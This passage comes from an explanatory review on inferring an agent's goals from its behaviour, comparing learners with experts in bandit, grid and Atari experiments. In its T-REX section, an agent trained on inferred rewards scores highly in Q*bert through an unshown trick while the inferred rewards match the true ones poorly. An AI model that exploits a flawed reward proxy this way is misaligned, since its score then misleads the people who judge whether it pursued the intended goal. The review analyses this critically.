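| 0% | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.16 |

The learner's first choice is random and reveals nothing. In the second round, it repeats its action 73 per cent of the time if it liked the fruit and 27 per cent if it did not, whatever the chance of a switch. The expert knows the odds, so it has less reason to favour either action as the odds approach 50:50. At 50:50, the learner's action had no effect on the fruit, so its reaction is superstition, but the reaction still reveals its taste.

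A learner's behaviour can also distinguish reward functions that differ only by shaping, which no amount of behaviour from a Boltzmann expert in one environment can do. Giles and Chan built an environment with four such reward functions. After watching the expert, the observer still gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent. After watching 500 episodes of a direct-evaluation learner with β = 5, the observer was practically certain of it.

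The earlier example of the film and the series shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose a subscriber reaches the middle of the series for the first time and watches the second episode. This gives them 4 under the original rewards and 0 under the shaped ones, while their estimate for switching off is still 0. With β = 1, the probability that they choose the second episode next time is 98 per cent under the original rewards and 50 per cent under the shaped ones. Once they have also tried switching off, this difference disappears.

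This works only if the observer knows what the learner expected at the start. A subscriber with the shaped rewards who began by expecting −4 from both options would behave exactly like one with the original rewards who began by expecting 0. Giles and Chan's observer knew that all estimates started at zero, but an observer of a real person would not know that person's starting estimates.

The results were less one-sided in environments that Giles and Chan had not designed to confuse the observer. In a 25-square grid with two prizes of unknown value, the Q-learner revealed more than the expert when β was 2, and the expert revealed more when β was 10. In random environments with three to six states, the Q-learner revealed less per episode but more in total, and usually overtook the expert within 30 episodes. Giles and Chan explain that the expert keeps giving the same highly informative evidence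 about the best way to act, whereas the learner gives weaker evidence about many different experiences.

### The cost of taking a learner for an expert

The grid had 25 candidate reward functions, so the observer initially gave each a probability of 4 per cent. When it treated the Q-learner as an expert, the probability it gave the true one was barely above 4 per cent after 181 episodes. The observer did about as badly when it treated the expert as a learner.

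In the fruit example, an observer who mistakes a learner for an expert can do worse than one who ignores its behaviour. Suppose there are no switches and the agent prefers apples. In 13 per cent of cases, a learner tries B at random, dislikes the banana, and picks B again anyway. An observer who takes it for an expert will then be 98 per cent sure that it prefers bananas, while one with the right model will be only 73 per cent sure. The first observer's average log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, is 1.29 bits. An observer who ignored the behaviour and guessed 50:50 would score 1 bit, which is better.

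An observer that had the details of the learning rule wrong usually inferred the rewards better than one that ignored learning altogether, except when the mismatch was most extreme. When the learner in the grid used λ = 0.5, an observer that assumed any λ from 0 to 0.8 gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20 per cent.

Treating a learner as an expert misled the observer most in the earliest episodes and less as the learner's behaviour stabilised. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise before researchers record their demonstrations. But the observer then never sees the most revealing part of the learning. All the experiments used simulated agents and short lists of candidate rewards, and Giles and Chan leave open whether these learners resemble people.

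### What each failed trial reveals

Guo and colleagues worked out how precisely an observer can infer rewards from a single learner in a bandit problem. The learner's exploration must depend on the rewards it receives, as it does in successive elimination. This algorithm tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average reward trails the leader's by at least

2√(2 ln T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried each remaining option. The margin allows for bad luck, so it shrinks as n grows.

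Suppose a subscriber with T = 10,000 evenings alternates between thrillers and comedies, and their enjoyment of each film is between 0 and 1. While they are still trying comedies, the gap between their average enjoyment of the two genres must be smaller than the margin, which is 0.86 after 100 comedies, 0.61 after 200 and 0.50 after 300. Each disappointing comedy that does not make them give up therefore lowers the upper limit on the gap. When they give up, the gap has just reached the margin, so an observer who sees this happen after 295 comedies can infer a gap of about 0.5.

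The subscriber's averages are uncertain, which adds a typical error of up to 0.04. No observer can do much better. Guo and colleagues prove that, whatever algorithm the learner uses, if it tries an option n times on average, the worst-case error in that option's inferred reward is at least of order 1/√n. Even an observer who saw the rewards would have only n of them to average. The error of their estimator exceeds this limit by at most a logarithmic factor, so an observer can learn almost as much from the learner's actions as from its rewards.

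A similar method works for upper-confidence-bound learners, which choose the option with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. The observer finds the last time the learner went back to the worse option before returning to the better one, and takes the difference between the two bonuses as the gap in average reward between the options. An observer who only counts how often the learner tried each option, without using the details of the algorithm, will not arrive at the true gap however long the record is.

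With two options, the error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the gap to the learner's total regret, so the error halves only if the learner loses about four times as much reward. Guo and colleagues vary the amount of exploration by replacing ln T with (T^α − 1)/α. For T = 10,000 evenings, setting α = 0.25 increases this term from 9.2 to 36. The table compares the two learners with two experts when the true gap is 0.5.

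| Subscriber | Comedies watched | Reward lost | Typical error in the inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 0 | 0 | Size of the gap unknown |
| Boltzmann expert, β = 10 | 67 | 33 | 0.01 |
| Learner, standard exploration | 295 | 147 | 0.04 |
| Learner, extra exploration | 1,152 | 576 | 0.02 |

The Boltzmann expert reveals more than either learner and loses less reward. It knows the gap from the start, so its choices depend on the true gap rather than on a limited sample of films. The learner reveals more only when compared with the perfect expert, and Guo and colleagues have this comparison in mind when they say exploration overcomes the ambiguity of optimal behaviour.

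The observer has to know how much the learner explores, just as it has to know β for the Boltzmann expert. If the observer assumes standard exploration and the subscriber is exploring more, the observer infers a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.5. It can still tell that one genre falls twice as far short of the best as another.

Observing an efficient learner for longer improves the estimate of its goals very little. The number of times it tries the worse option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so extending the record from a million rounds to a trillion would reduce the error by about 30 per cent.

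Guo and colleagues also tested their method on simulated searches, based partly on laboratory data, for the best way to charge a battery. Their estimates of how long batteries would last under each charging protocol improved as the search went on, so someone with only the sequence of experiments could estimate the results without repeating them. *IBCB* (2024) extends the problem to learners that face a new set of options at each step and update their policy only after each batch of choices.

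For learners that choose at random, Petriconi and colleagues use the choice probabilities instead of the moment of giving up. In their model, the probability of choosing an option shows how many standard deviations its estimated reward lies above or below a threshold shared by all the options. The observer can calculate these standard deviations because they depend on how often the learner has tried each option, not on the rewards it received. Suppose the subscriber has watched 100 thrillers and 25 comedies, and now picks thrillers 80 per cent of the time. If the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, a version of the model based on the normal distribution implies that the subscriber's estimated reward is 0.25 higher for thrillers than for comedies. The true gap may differ, because the subscriber has seen only 25 comedies.

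### Ranking attempts instead of modelling them

An observer who does not know the learning rule may still know which attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this in a method called T-REX. It trains a neural network to assign rewards so that better attempts have higher totals. If two attempts have inferred totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the second is better is

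exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A reward function that is zero everywhere gives each attempt in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being ranked higher, so any clear ranking is evidence against it. An agent trained on the inferred rewards can also outperform the best attempt it was shown.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 attempts per game taken from successive stages of an algorithm's training and ranked by true score. The agent trained on the inferred rewards beat the best attempt in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best attempt scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best attempt scored 13,235. In Q*bert it scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best attempt, although the inferred rewards matched the true ones poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge that appeared in none of the attempts. Its high score is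 therefore weak evidence that T-REX had inferred the goal correctly.

For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also replaced the true ranking with the order in which the learner had made the attempts. The results were comparable in most cases, so an observer may be able to learn from improvement over time without anyone judging the attempts. In one robot task, the method tolerated ranking errors in about 15 per cent of pairs of attempts, but those errors came from randomly swapping neighbouring attempts. When a subscriber wrongly gives up thrillers, their choices get worse and stay worse, so ordering them by time systematically reverses the true ranking.

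Update-based methods, such as the one Jacq and colleagues published in the same year, use both how the policy changes and which version is better. More recently, Kim and colleagues showed that rankings can leave a permanent error. They constructed sets of demonstrations from which their own method recovers suitable rewards almost perfectly, but the truly optimal policy falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount under any reward function that a ranking method returns. Rankings also don't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things, like those in the grid experiment who each knew a different portal.

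### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried to explain mistakes instead of treating them as noise. Their agents may be wrong about the world, so one might walk to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. They may also plan inconsistently, because they divide a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. This makes a nearby reward disproportionately tempting. A naive agent heading for a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way, while a sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route.

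The observer infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In one test the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the long way round. A model that did not allow for inconsistent planning inferred a preference for doughnuts, but the full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. In another test, people wrote their own explanations of an agent's route, and the three most common types were also the three the model rated highest.

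This is evidence that the model's reasoning somewhat resembles people's, but not that its answers are correct. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people with known rewards. They changed one part of the planning calculation at a time to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In random environments, an observer who knew the bias could infer rewards more accurately from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. This was true for some strength of every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses.

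In one driving example, a driver who plans seven steps ahead merges into traffic in much the same way however much they care about speed. A driver who plans three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. Watching the short-sighted driver removed half of the observer's uncertainty about the rewards, while watching the one who planned further ahead removed 0.3 per cent.

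When Chan, Critch and Dragan treated biased people as noisily rational, the observer sometimes did worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs, as in the fruit example. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do better. These biases were permanent, so the study does not show that learning in particular is informative.

### When each side is right

A learner's behaviour reveals more about its goals than an expert's when the expert would act the same way under several plausible reward functions but the learner would respond to them differently. The observer must also know roughly how the learner learns and what it expected at the start. Exploration on a fixed schedule doesn't help distinguish the reward functions, because it doesn't depend on the rewards received. The behaviour of some poor learners does, such as the person in the assistive bandit who repeats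 an option after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0.

An expert is the better source of evidence about goals when it makes occasional mistakes of a known kind, as the Boltzmann subscriber does, or when its actions have predictable results. It is also the safer choice when the observer needs to know only the best action or cannot model how the learner learns.

Inferring an agent's goals is hardest when the observer does not know whether the agent has finished learning. Giles and Chan suggest inferring the learning rule along with the rewards. This could work with a short list of plausible rules, but if the list includes every possible rule, the sceptics' objection applies again.
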